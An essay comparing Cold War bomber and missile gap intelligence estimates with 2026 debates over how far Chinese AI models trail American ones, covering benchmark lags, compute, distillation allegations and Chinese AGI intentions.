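CIA scientists tracked Soviet launches with radar and other sensors. By the summer of 1958 they had counted six ICBM tests, and then the tests stopped for months. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, believed CIA staff were hiding tests from Dulles, and he went with Symington to tell Dulles so.

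Lanphier was right that a count of six Soviet missile tests did not fit a forecast that the Soviet Union was about to deploy a hundred missiles. His own company, Convair, would test a missile at least twenty times before calling it ready. Either the test count or the forecast had to be wrong, and Lanphier, whose company stood to gain from a large American order, decided it was the count. A committee under an Air Force colonel looked for the missing tests and found none. Its best guess was that Lanphier's sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles.

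Dulles then waited for more tests. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts, led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, compared the record with its own forecast from the previous November. The panel had expected 20 to 30 further tests by July, and there had been 15. It concluded that the Soviets were working at a deliberate pace, a big change from the crash programme the agencies had suspected since Sputnik.

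Analysts also shifted from mostly estimating how many missiles the Soviets could build to judging how many they intended to build. A secretary of defense had told Congress in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have a three-to-one lead, and in January 1960 his successor said there was no gap. Senator Lyndon Johnson suspected that officials had changed their method of estimating to suit the administration. He called Dulles to a closed hearing on 29 January, where a committee lawyer cross-examined him until the evening. Dulles insisted that new evidence had changed the estimate.

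Asking about intentions was reasonable, but it let analysts put their own ideas about Soviet needs into the answer. The United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, approved by the agency heads on 9 February 1960, forecast 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The forecast rested partly on calculations of how many missiles the Soviets would want for various purposes. Army and Navy intelligence chose the bottom of the range. The State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force leaned towards the top, with the Air Force choosing 185. All of them thought more than 200 was unlikely.

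The main disagreement was about later years and Soviet aims. Most of the board thought the Soviet Union wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if it expected one. The Air Force thought the Soviets sought "decisive military superiority" and would have 640 ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1963, while the others expected 350 to 450. The actual number was 91, according to Parkinson and Potter. In 1961 it was four, so even the Army and Navy estimates for that year were too high by a factor of 35.

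#### Looking for the missiles

After the hearing, an angry Dulles ordered the agencies to pool their intelligence. The Air Force had its own list of suspected missile sites and handed it over only under pressure. By April 1960, an interagency working group had reviewed about 95 possible Soviet ICBM sites. It confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and could not identify any operational ICBMs elsewhere. Of the other sites, it rated none as probable, four as possible and twelve as undetermined, and it considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

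This didn't settle the matter, because the U-2 had photographed only part of the country and the missiles could have been elsewhere. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst who worked with Proctor, asked American contractors what it took to put missiles into the field. He concluded that a force of 500 would need numerous factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps half a million. The Soviets could hide a missile, but a workforce that large should have left some trace, and nobody had found any. Officers at the Strategic Air Command drew the opposite conclusion and gave briefings on ICBMs hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

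On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. He had been on his way to photograph several suspected ICBM sites, including Plesetsk and Yur'ya in northern Russia. Both were ICBM sites, and the one at Yur'ya was for a newer missile. Photographs of them might have raised doubts about the whole forecast a year sooner. Instead, Eisenhower stopped the flights, and that August the agencies produced an estimate with 36 dissenting footnotes. The Air Force forecast that the Soviets would have 700 ICBMs in mid-1963, while the CIA forecast 400 and the Army and the Navy forecast 200.

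The Army and the Navy came closest, working from the same data, but a disinterested reader of the evidence might not have sided with them. Both competed with the Air Force for money and stood to gain if the Soviets had few missiles. Kaplan adds that colleagues discounted the Navy's figures because its intelligence chief had for years refused to believe that the Soviets had built an atomic bomb.

John F. Kennedy, one of several senators who had backed the generals against Eisenhower's defence policy, campaigned for president in 1960 on the charge that the Republicans had let a missile gap open. Eisenhower didn't believe in it. In 1958 he had asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him suspicious of claims about a missile gap. But he had kept the U-2 secret from Congress, so for years he couldn't explain why he was calm, and critics took him for complacent.

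How far Kennedy can be blamed depends on what he knew. Dulles told the senators at the January hearing that the Air Force expected a much faster build-up than everyone else, so Kaplan can't be entirely right that nobody in the Senate realised how widely the agencies disagreed. Kennedy had some excuse for worrying about a gap, because officials had been forecasting one until quite recently, but much less for speaking of it as an established fact when the secretary of defense had denied it and the agencies could not agree.

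#### The satellites

In August 1960 an American satellite in a programme called Corona returned its film to earth for the first time. The mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Their quality was poor and they showed no missile sites, but a mission in December photographed Plesetsk. Satellites could do what the U-2 could not, which was to cover so much of the country that failing to find missiles began to mean something. (The two governments later relied on satellites to check each other's compliance with arms treaties.)

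In the spring of 1961, a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, told his British and American handlers that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the Soviet ICBM force barely existed. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have a great many missiles, because it had millions of people working on them.

Even then the estimates came down slowly. In June 1961 the agencies thought the Soviets had 50 to 100 ICBMs in place, but the Army and the Navy said "a few" and the Air Force said at least 120. The drafters admitted they couldn't tell whether they had found so little because of Soviet secrecy or because there was little to find. Over the summer better photographs showed that some suspected sites had no missiles and others were still under construction. On 21 September the agencies lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers able to fire at the United States, and said the number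 would not rise much in the following months.

Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND analyst and later the leaker of the Pentagon Papers, wrote in his memoirs that the Soviets had exactly four missiles. His number does not really conflict with the estimate, because it comes from later study of the whole Soviet programme. Garthoff gives the same number. In September 1961 analysts could see as many as 50 pads in use or under construction, and a panel of experts judged that no more than 25 could be working. The estimate that ended the missile gap was therefore between two and a half and six times too high, but the error no longer mattered much because 25 missiles were too few to disarm the United States.

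The Soviets had so few ICBMs because their first, the SS-6, was a poor weapon. It was enormous, needed elaborate launching facilities, and could not stay fueled for long. Moscow decided to wait for a better missile. American analysts had seen the SS-6 fly repeatedly and had naturally assumed that the Soviets would deploy it.

The table compares the main forecasts with what the two countries had. The last three forecasts are from the missile gap, which followed the bomber gap. The American figure for 1961 is the number of Atlas missiles the United States was planning in 1957.

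| Estimate | Forecast for the Soviet Union | Soviet number, as later known | American number |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1956 (NIE 11-56) | 700 heavy bombers by mid-1959 | At most 150 | Nearly 500 B-52s |
| December 1957 (SNIE 11-10-57) | Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 | 65 planned |
| February 1960 (NIE 11-8-59) | 140–200 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 | 65 planned |
| August 1960 (NIE 11-8-60) | About 50 (Army, Navy) to about 200 (Air Force) by mid-1961 | 4 | 65 planned |
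| June 1961 (NIE 11-8-61) | 50–100 ICBMs already in place | 4 | 65 planned |
| September 1961 (NIE 11-8/1-61) | 10–25 launchers already in place | 4 | 65 planned |
| October 1963 (NIE 11-8-63) | 400–700 ICBMs by mid-1969 | 858 | More than 1,000 |
| October 1964 (NIE 11-8-64) | 400–700 ICBMs by mid-1970 | 1,371 | More than 1,000 |
| October 1965 (NIE 11-8-65) | 500–800 ICBMs by mid-1970 | 1,371 | More than 1,000 |

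### What the gaps caused

The missile gap was certainly a false alarm, but it's less clear how much of the arms build-up it caused. People who compare AI warnings to the missile gap usually mean that a false alarm caused a build-up.

The Air Force wanted more bombers long before Aviation Day. In January 1948, a presidential commission asked for 120 more than President Truman thought wise, according to Arms Control Wonk. The B-52, America's new heavy bomber, was already entering service when the Bisons flew over Moscow. The bomber gap led Congress, after Symington's hearings, to give the Air Force about $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested.

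The main missile programmes also came before the panic or grew out of work already under way. In November 1957 the United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. After Sputnik, Bird and Bird write, the government started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By February 1960, nearly a year before Kennedy took office, the approved plans already included a large number of missiles in protected sites after 1961. Kennedy then accelerated Minuteman, a smaller missile for underground silos, and the submarine-launched Polaris.

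The alarm therefore made the build-up faster and larger, but it probably did not start it. What happened after the alarm ended is a better test of its influence. From September 1961 the Kennedy administration knew that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. Carl Kaysen, an economist and Kennedy's deputy national security adviser, doubted the planned number of missiles because he suspected that it rested on an exaggerated estimate of the Soviet force. The administration refused the several thousand ICBMs that the Air Force wanted, but by Garthoff's count the country still added 1,060 missiles and bombers to its strategic forces between 1963 and 1967.

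Perhaps the missile gap mattered less than people think, and the United States would have built about a thousand ICBMs without it. Or perhaps the gap had already had its effect by 1961, when the contracts, the factories and the Air Force's expectations were in place and no president could easily cut them back. The second explanation seems to me more likely to account for Kaysen's failure, but we can't tell from the numbers alone which is right.

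The Manhattan Project had followed the same pattern. Many scientists had joined it because they feared a German bomb, but Hitler never made a crash effort to build one, as the Bulletin article recounts. In November 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies into Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around then because the reason for it had gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan the following August.

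The Soviet government responded defiantly when the United States dispelled the idea of a missile gap. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver by striking first. Two days later the Soviet defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told a Communist Party congress that such threats did not frighten his country. The Soviets exploded the largest bomb in history on 30 October, but the test can't have been a reply to Gilpatric because Khrushchev had announced it before the speech.

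Khrushchev had used his imaginary missiles to put pressure on the West, and he lost that leverage when Gilpatric's speech exposed the bluff during a crisis over Berlin. A year later he secretly sent missiles to Cuba. Garthoff traces the crisis that followed to Soviet weakness in long-range weapons, which medium-range missiles close to Florida would have partly offset. That does not mean the speech caused the Cuban crisis, but correcting the false alarm did not calm the rivalry, because it humiliated Khrushchev.

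### The opposite mistake

The agencies also missed a threat in Cuba. They agreed unanimously that the Soviets would probably not put long-range missiles there. Shortly afterward, U-2 flights found the missiles before the Soviets had finished installing them.

U.S. intelligence agencies underestimated some Soviet weapons throughout the bomber and missile gap years. In the mid-1950s they expected the Soviet force of medium-range jet bombers to level off at about 700, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. In 1960 they thought Moscow wanted about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it ended up with 709. These weapons threatened Western Europe and American bases there, and the Soviets were deploying the missiles while Americans worried about ICBMs that did not exist.

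Kaufmann tests for threat inflation by checking whether errors all run in the same direction, and by that test the record is mixed. Analysts overestimated the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States and underestimated those that could reach its allies. Garthoff attributes this to Americans assuming that Soviet planners shared their priorities. The Soviet government saw the American nuclear forces based around its borders as the nearest danger, so it gave priority to weapons that could hit them.

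The largest underestimate came after satellites had supposedly solved the problem. The Soviet ICBM force levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965. In October 1964 the agencies forecast 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1970 and stated without dissent that they did not believe the Soviets would aim to match the United States in total strategic missiles and bombers. They repeated this judgment for four years. By 1970 the Soviets had 1,371 ICBM launchers and had overtaken the Americans.

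The Air Force, which had been the most alarmed in 1960, was wrong in the same direction in 1964, when its dissenting forecast was 600 to 900. In June 1961 it had predicted that the Soviets would have 1,450 ICBMs by the middle of 1966, a number they reached in 1971. That prediction was far too high for the years that mattered to the budget, but the Air Force's assumption that Moscow would not be satisfied with a small force held up better than its critics' views. Penkovskiy had said much the same in the report that described the missile gap as a hoax.

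The agencies made this error because they misjudged what Soviet leaders would decide next, which better photographs could not have shown. Satellites kept their counts of existing launchers accurate throughout the mid-1960s, and their forecasts for a year or two ahead were also accurate because silos take time to dig. But analysts assumed that Moscow would stop at a few hundred well-protected missiles, since that many are enough to deter an attack. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and was building more than a thousand.

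The agencies had come close to the right answer in February 1960, when the United States Intelligence Board pointed out that the protected missile sites in America's plans would sharply increase the number of ICBMs the Soviets needed. By 1964 the United States was rapidly filling those sites. Anyone who took the security dilemma seriously should have expected a Soviet response, but Garthoff says American estimates hardly ever treated Soviet plans as partly a reaction to American ones.

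In the estimates, analysts based their low forecasts on the belief that the Soviets wanted only a satisfactory deterrent. Embarrassment over the missile gap may also have led them to overcorrect. From 1965 they raised the forecast each year as the evidence changed, but for several years it was still too low. In 1965 they forecast 500 to 800 by 1970, and in 1966 they forecast 800 to 1,100 by 1971. They did not conclude until 1969 that Moscow wanted at least rough parity.

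The missed build-up did less military harm than one would expect from the numbers. The United States had stopped adding missiles and bombers in 1967 because it was putting several warheads on each missile instead. In 1980 it still had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. The same error could have been dangerous if the United States had had a smaller lead in multiple-warhead technology.

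The political damage was greater. After the agencies had guessed low for years, hard-liners argued that the CIA was complacent about Soviet aims as well as Soviet numbers. In 1976 a group of them, known as Team B, got permission to write a rival estimate. What Garthoff calls a "second missile gap" alarm began in the same decade and lasted into the early 1980s. It concerned the accuracy and power of Soviet missiles, which people feared could destroy American missiles in their silos.

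## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Americans who warned of a gap during the Cold War said that the Soviet Union was ahead, but those who warn about Chinese AI usually say that China is close behind and gaining. Exaggerating the danger today would mean understating the gap, rather than overstating it as people did in the 1950s. Most people who give these warnings agree that America leads, so pointing that out doesn't answer them.

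There is good evidence that Chinese models are close behind American ones. Most careful measurements from 2026 put China's best models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The claim that China is gaining is harder to support, because the lag has shrunk on some tests and grown on others.

### Turning scores into months

Testers score an AI model by counting how many tasks it gets right on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. Several organisations combine many benchmarks into a single index. To find the lag, they measure the time between a Chinese model's release and the earliest date on which an American model scored as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the same method to compare a newer model with its rivals. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the index of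 the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level a little over three months earlier. The best American model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

A shortcut for estimating the lag in time is to divide the gap in points by the yearly rise in the frontier, the best score anyone has reached so far. If the frontier rises 14 index points a year, a model 4 points behind trails by 4/14 of a year, or about 3.4 months. If the frontier rose only 7 points a year, the same 4 points would be a lag of nearly seven months. So when American companies speed up, a Chinese model can fall further behind in points while its lag in months stays the same.

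The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model as good as the best American model of three months earlier, and nobody in China improves on it for another five months. The lag is three months on release day and eight months just before the next release. Anyone who measures only on release days will underestimate the usual lag.

### The measurements of 2026

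Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models, which people can use only through the developer's servers. This is roughly a comparison of China with America, since the strongest open models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American. Epoch averages the lag across every day of a period. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the open models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index. Its earlier calculation, for January 2023 to October 2025, gave an average of three months.

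The four-month estimate favours the open models. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated its index many times on random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of recalculations. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. Dividing the 8-point gap by the rate of 14 points a year gives a similar lag of just under seven months.

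The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag when it tested V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April. V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI (2026) estimates each model's ability *θ* and each task's difficulty *δ* by fitting the test results to a formula in which the model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)). It then converts the abilities into scores. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5 would solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

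DeepSeek's own account of V4 was much more flattering. The company claimed big improvements in knowledge, reasoning and the ability to carry out complex tasks with little supervision. CAISI interpreted the results in DeepSeek's technical report as putting V4 about level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were only two months old.

Both figures describe the same model, and the choice of tests explains most of the difference. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100 per cent, so those tests barely distinguished the models. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps secret, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 78 per cent. DeepSeek could choose which results to publish, while CAISI committed to a list of tests before it saw the results.

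Part of CAISI's job is to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", so it might prefer to find Chinese models inferior. But its results for GLM-5.2 agree fairly well with those of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI reached the same conclusion after giving models 70 short hacking tasks with five attempts at each. The two bodies sometimes work together, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

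The British institute also had the models attack a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) therefore gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. This is the best evidence that China is gaining, although AISI says the result doesn't show whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

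The table lists the main results by date. The last two come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models, many subjects | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five subjects | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results, as read by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and American models | 2 months |
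| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models, questions about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four, while AISI's estimate of the hacking lag fell. Epoch's October estimate of the hacking lag is at the high end of AISI's July range, but the two used different tests, so the lag may not have grown between July and October.

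By late November 2026, the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported these scores and said the lag could reach nine months. The nine-month figure is a projection, and a recent change to Artificial Analysis's method had lowered Chinese scores somewhat.

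### How the choice of measure changes the gap

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index soon after its release in July 2026. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released better models. Both ranks appear in an Associated Press story that The Korea Times ran under the headline *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. A rank counts the models ahead but doesn't measure how far ahead they are, so a burst of American releases can push a Chinese model down six places in two months.

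Kimi K3 also looked weaker on a narrower test a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Given 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control, while the best models did so with about 20 of them. Still, it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so a model can be dangerous even when it trails badly.

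Percentages can mislead in a similar way. On 5 October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at a record low of 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), the figure came from comparing scores on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash got 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. The same calculation on the Artificial Analysis scores from November gives a gap of 28 per cent. To convert either percentage into months, we would need to know how fast the leading score on that benchmark was rising.

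News outlets can draw opposite conclusions from the same model. In November, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the gap had "narrowed again", partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. Tom's Hardware cited Kimi K3.1 Pro as evidence that China was slipping. SuperCLUE, a Chinese ranking with no obvious bias toward American models, supports the less alarming view. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) lists its November scores as 73.62 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 61.46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

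#### Models outsiders can't test

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one. Epoch thinks its estimate of the lag is too low, because the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

The measured gap also depends on whether American models are tested with their safeguards on. CAISI tested versions of recent American models with some safeguards switched off, because safeguards make models refuse dangerous requests. That is the right way to compare what the two countries can build, but it overstates the American lead in hacking if the question is what an ordinary user can get a model to do.

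#### Computing power

Measured by computing power, the gap is much wider. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It estimates about eleven times as many for GPT-5, but labels that figure speculative. The gap in chip speed is also large. Tom's Hardware gives Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT a top speed of 2 petaflops (2,000 trillion operations a second), compared with 50 for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when running models.

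Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks a shortage of advanced chips and memory is what holds China back. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian says that people mistake China's other resources for capability. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which was part of Aschenbrenner's case that it could compete. But Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and spare power can't train a model without chips.

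Computing power is a better guide to who can keep improving than to who is ahead now. Chinese models trail American ones by only a short time, despite China's shortage of chips. This might mean that Chinese engineers are unusually efficient, in which case a large new supply of chips would be a real reason for alarm. Or it might mean that they rely partly on work done by others.

#### Copying

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities" against advanced American models. Distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one, is common throughout the industry, but the agencies allege that Chinese firms used unauthorised access to extract capabilities that American companies had restricted. Beijing rejects the claims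 as unfounded and accuses the United States of wanting a monopoly. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that the allegations were still contested, The Korea Times reports.

If the agencies are right, a short lag is weaker evidence that China is about to overtake America. A company that learns from American models can stay a few months behind them for years, but copying alone won't put it in front. America would also find it hard to lengthen its lead just by building better models, because its rivals would learn something from each one it sold. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than its general ranking implied.

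If copying matters a great deal to Chinese progress, the lag should grow as defences against distillation spread. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. But that autumn the Commerce Department also tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it can't get enough chips. A longer lag in 2027 could come from either better defences or a shortage of computing power.

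### The DeepSeek surprise of January 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. The release unsettled stock markets around the world, and American politicians soon began discussing it. The release is the closest thing so far to a test of how well observers judge Chinese AI.

OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. An open Chinese rival, DeepSeek's R1, followed four months later, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models' results on a benchmark called WeirdML. Past experience had suggested a longer delay, because Meta's open model Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match OpenAI's GPT-4.

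Some of the reasons for American confidence were sound. In 2022, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article told policy makers not to panic over an "AI gap", because the United States and its allies led in chips, influential research and talent. The talent has mostly stayed. Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working in America in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. These advantages kept America ahead, but by less than a year.

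Epoch described DeepSeek's R1 at the time as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. But R1 didn't fully catch up on WeirdML, and OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, in December 2024. On Epoch's index, o3 scores 147.3, while the improved R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025 scores 142.2. People who thought R1 had drawn level were comparing it with what OpenAI was selling rather than with OpenAI's best model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, saying that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

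Chinese models did not overtake American ones in the year after R1's release. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones. In November, CAISI (2025) called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, but found that it was still behind. On LiveBench, no Chinese model ranked as high as V4.1 Flash between R1's release and September 2026. Observers had underestimated how fast China could follow, and many then overreacted by treating one quick success as the start of a trend. Qian thinks many people in Washington are "still living in the DeepSeek shock" and suspect that China has a secret advantage that the benchmarks miss.

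The people who were alarmed were partly right, though. A country that stays six months behind a fast-moving frontier will soon have what the leader has now. Cloutier and colleagues say that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic its money, which they don't think was true of R1. A warning that China will have dangerous hacking tools within a year can be sound even if the lag never shrinks.

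### How easily a country could bluff

Missy Cummings worries that AI is easier to fake than hardware. The Soviet bluff at the 1955 air show needed at least some real bombers. With AI, she thinks "the perception of AI prowess may be just as important as having such capabilities".

A mild form of this already happens with benchmarks. A developer can train a model on questions like those in a public test until its score rises much more than its general ability. American companies can do this too, but Epoch says open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in November so that developers can't train on most of it.

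But outright fakery is hard with a model that anyone can download. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on computers it controlled, using some tests that the models' makers had never seen. It could not have done this with a model that exists only inside a company or an army. Cummings's warning matters most for those models, because outsiders have to rely on demonstrations and published scores.

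## Whether China is trying to reach AGI first, and the error of mirror imaging

Testers can download a Chinese model and measure what it can do, but they can't test what China's leaders want. Chinese models could match American ones even if no one in Beijing had set out to reach AGI first, and a country trying as hard as it could might still be half a year behind.

The public evidence suggests that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, while the government mainly wants AI to strengthen the economy, the state's security and China's independence from American technology. Nobody has produced good public evidence of a state programme to reach AGI first. But Beijing reacts quickly when an American company shows that it has something dangerous, so its aims may change between 2026 and 2028.

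### Why intent is harder to estimate than capability

Analysts can count the silos a missile force needs, or the chips and electricity a large AI model needs, but an intention may exist only in the heads of a few people. Those people may be undecided, or they may have decided to act only if a rival acts first. American forecasts of the mid-1960s were wrong even though the counts of Soviet silos were accurate.

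China has no single aim for AI, because the founder of an AI company, a minister worried about spies and a provincial official who subsidises a data centre to create jobs want different things. Outsiders often can't infer the aim from the activity, since a new data centre could train an AGI or run chatbots for car makers.

When analysts lack evidence about a rival's intentions, they tend to ask what they would do themselves. Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA for decades, gives an example in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In 1977 American intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because they couldn't think of an enemy on whom South Africa could usefully drop a nuclear bomb, but South Africa went on to build six.

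Heuer accepts that an analyst with no insight into a foreign government may have nothing better than mirror imaging to go on, but he thinks the result deserves little confidence. In his chapter *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, he recommends stating assumptions openly and checking whether a different assumption would change the conclusion. Suppose an analyst concludes that Beijing is racing to AGI, then finds she can't support this without assuming that Xi Jinping thinks about AGI as the head of OpenAI does. Her conclusion rests on that assumption rather than on knowledge of Xi.

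### The evidence that Beijing is not racing

The broadest statement of current Chinese AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. It doesn't mention AGI. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes it as a strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. The initiative covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, governance and international cooperation, including smart homes and care for the elderly. Its main targets are more than 70 per cent take-up of AI devices and software agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

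The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but only in a call to explore paths towards it. Ministries and provinces take their priorities from these plans, so such cautious wording suggests a research interest without a deadline. Neither document rules out a secret programme like the American Manhattan Project.

Translation can make Chinese interest in AGI look stronger than it is. The usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, means roughly "general-purpose AI". It can refer to human-level AI or to any system that handles many kinds of task, as today's chatbots do. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top bodies, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. An American who reads "AGI" in the translation may think the Politburo adopted OpenAI's mission, when it may only have meant that China needed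 something like ChatGPT.

However, Chinese experts who follow the American debate evidently know what Americans mean by "AGI". *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), on AI development, use and governance in China and the United States, by Xiao, Sun and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing, uses the Chinese term in its introduction. The chapter the introduction refers to has "AGI" in Latin letters in its title and compares the Chinese and American paths to it.

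China hasn't pooled its computing power either. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and others compete for scarce chips and each train their own models, which is a wasteful way to reach AGI quickly. They also spend much less than American companies. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud computing and AI over three years. Amazon planned to spend about $100 billion in 2025 alone, mostly on AI.

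The spending gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the American ban on selling advanced chips to China. If Chinese companies can't buy the chips, their low spending reflects limited supply and is poor evidence of their ambitions. The shortage doesn't explain the failure to centralise, because scarcity makes pooling chips more attractive, so that failure is stronger evidence that the state is not in a hurry.

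Chinese state media also give some space to people who would rather go slowly. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a commentator from the party newspaper People's Daily interviews Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who wants safety to come first. This would be odd during a crash programme, though a newspaper interview doesn't establish what government policy is.

### The evidence on the other side

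Several people who run Chinese AI companies say they want AGI. Liang has called it DeepSeek's destination. Z.ai has the same goal, according to a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). Z.ai's co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July that the company would focus for the next two years on building AI that can improve itself, which he called the "Touch High Project". People who believe in a decisive strategic advantage worry most about self-improving AI. Tang also promised a large investment in what he called "extreme safety governance".

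In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in public, telling a conference that AGI now looked certain and that superintelligence would follow. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) cites an NBC News report on this change in rhetoric. The report challenged the common view that China cares only about practical uses of AI.

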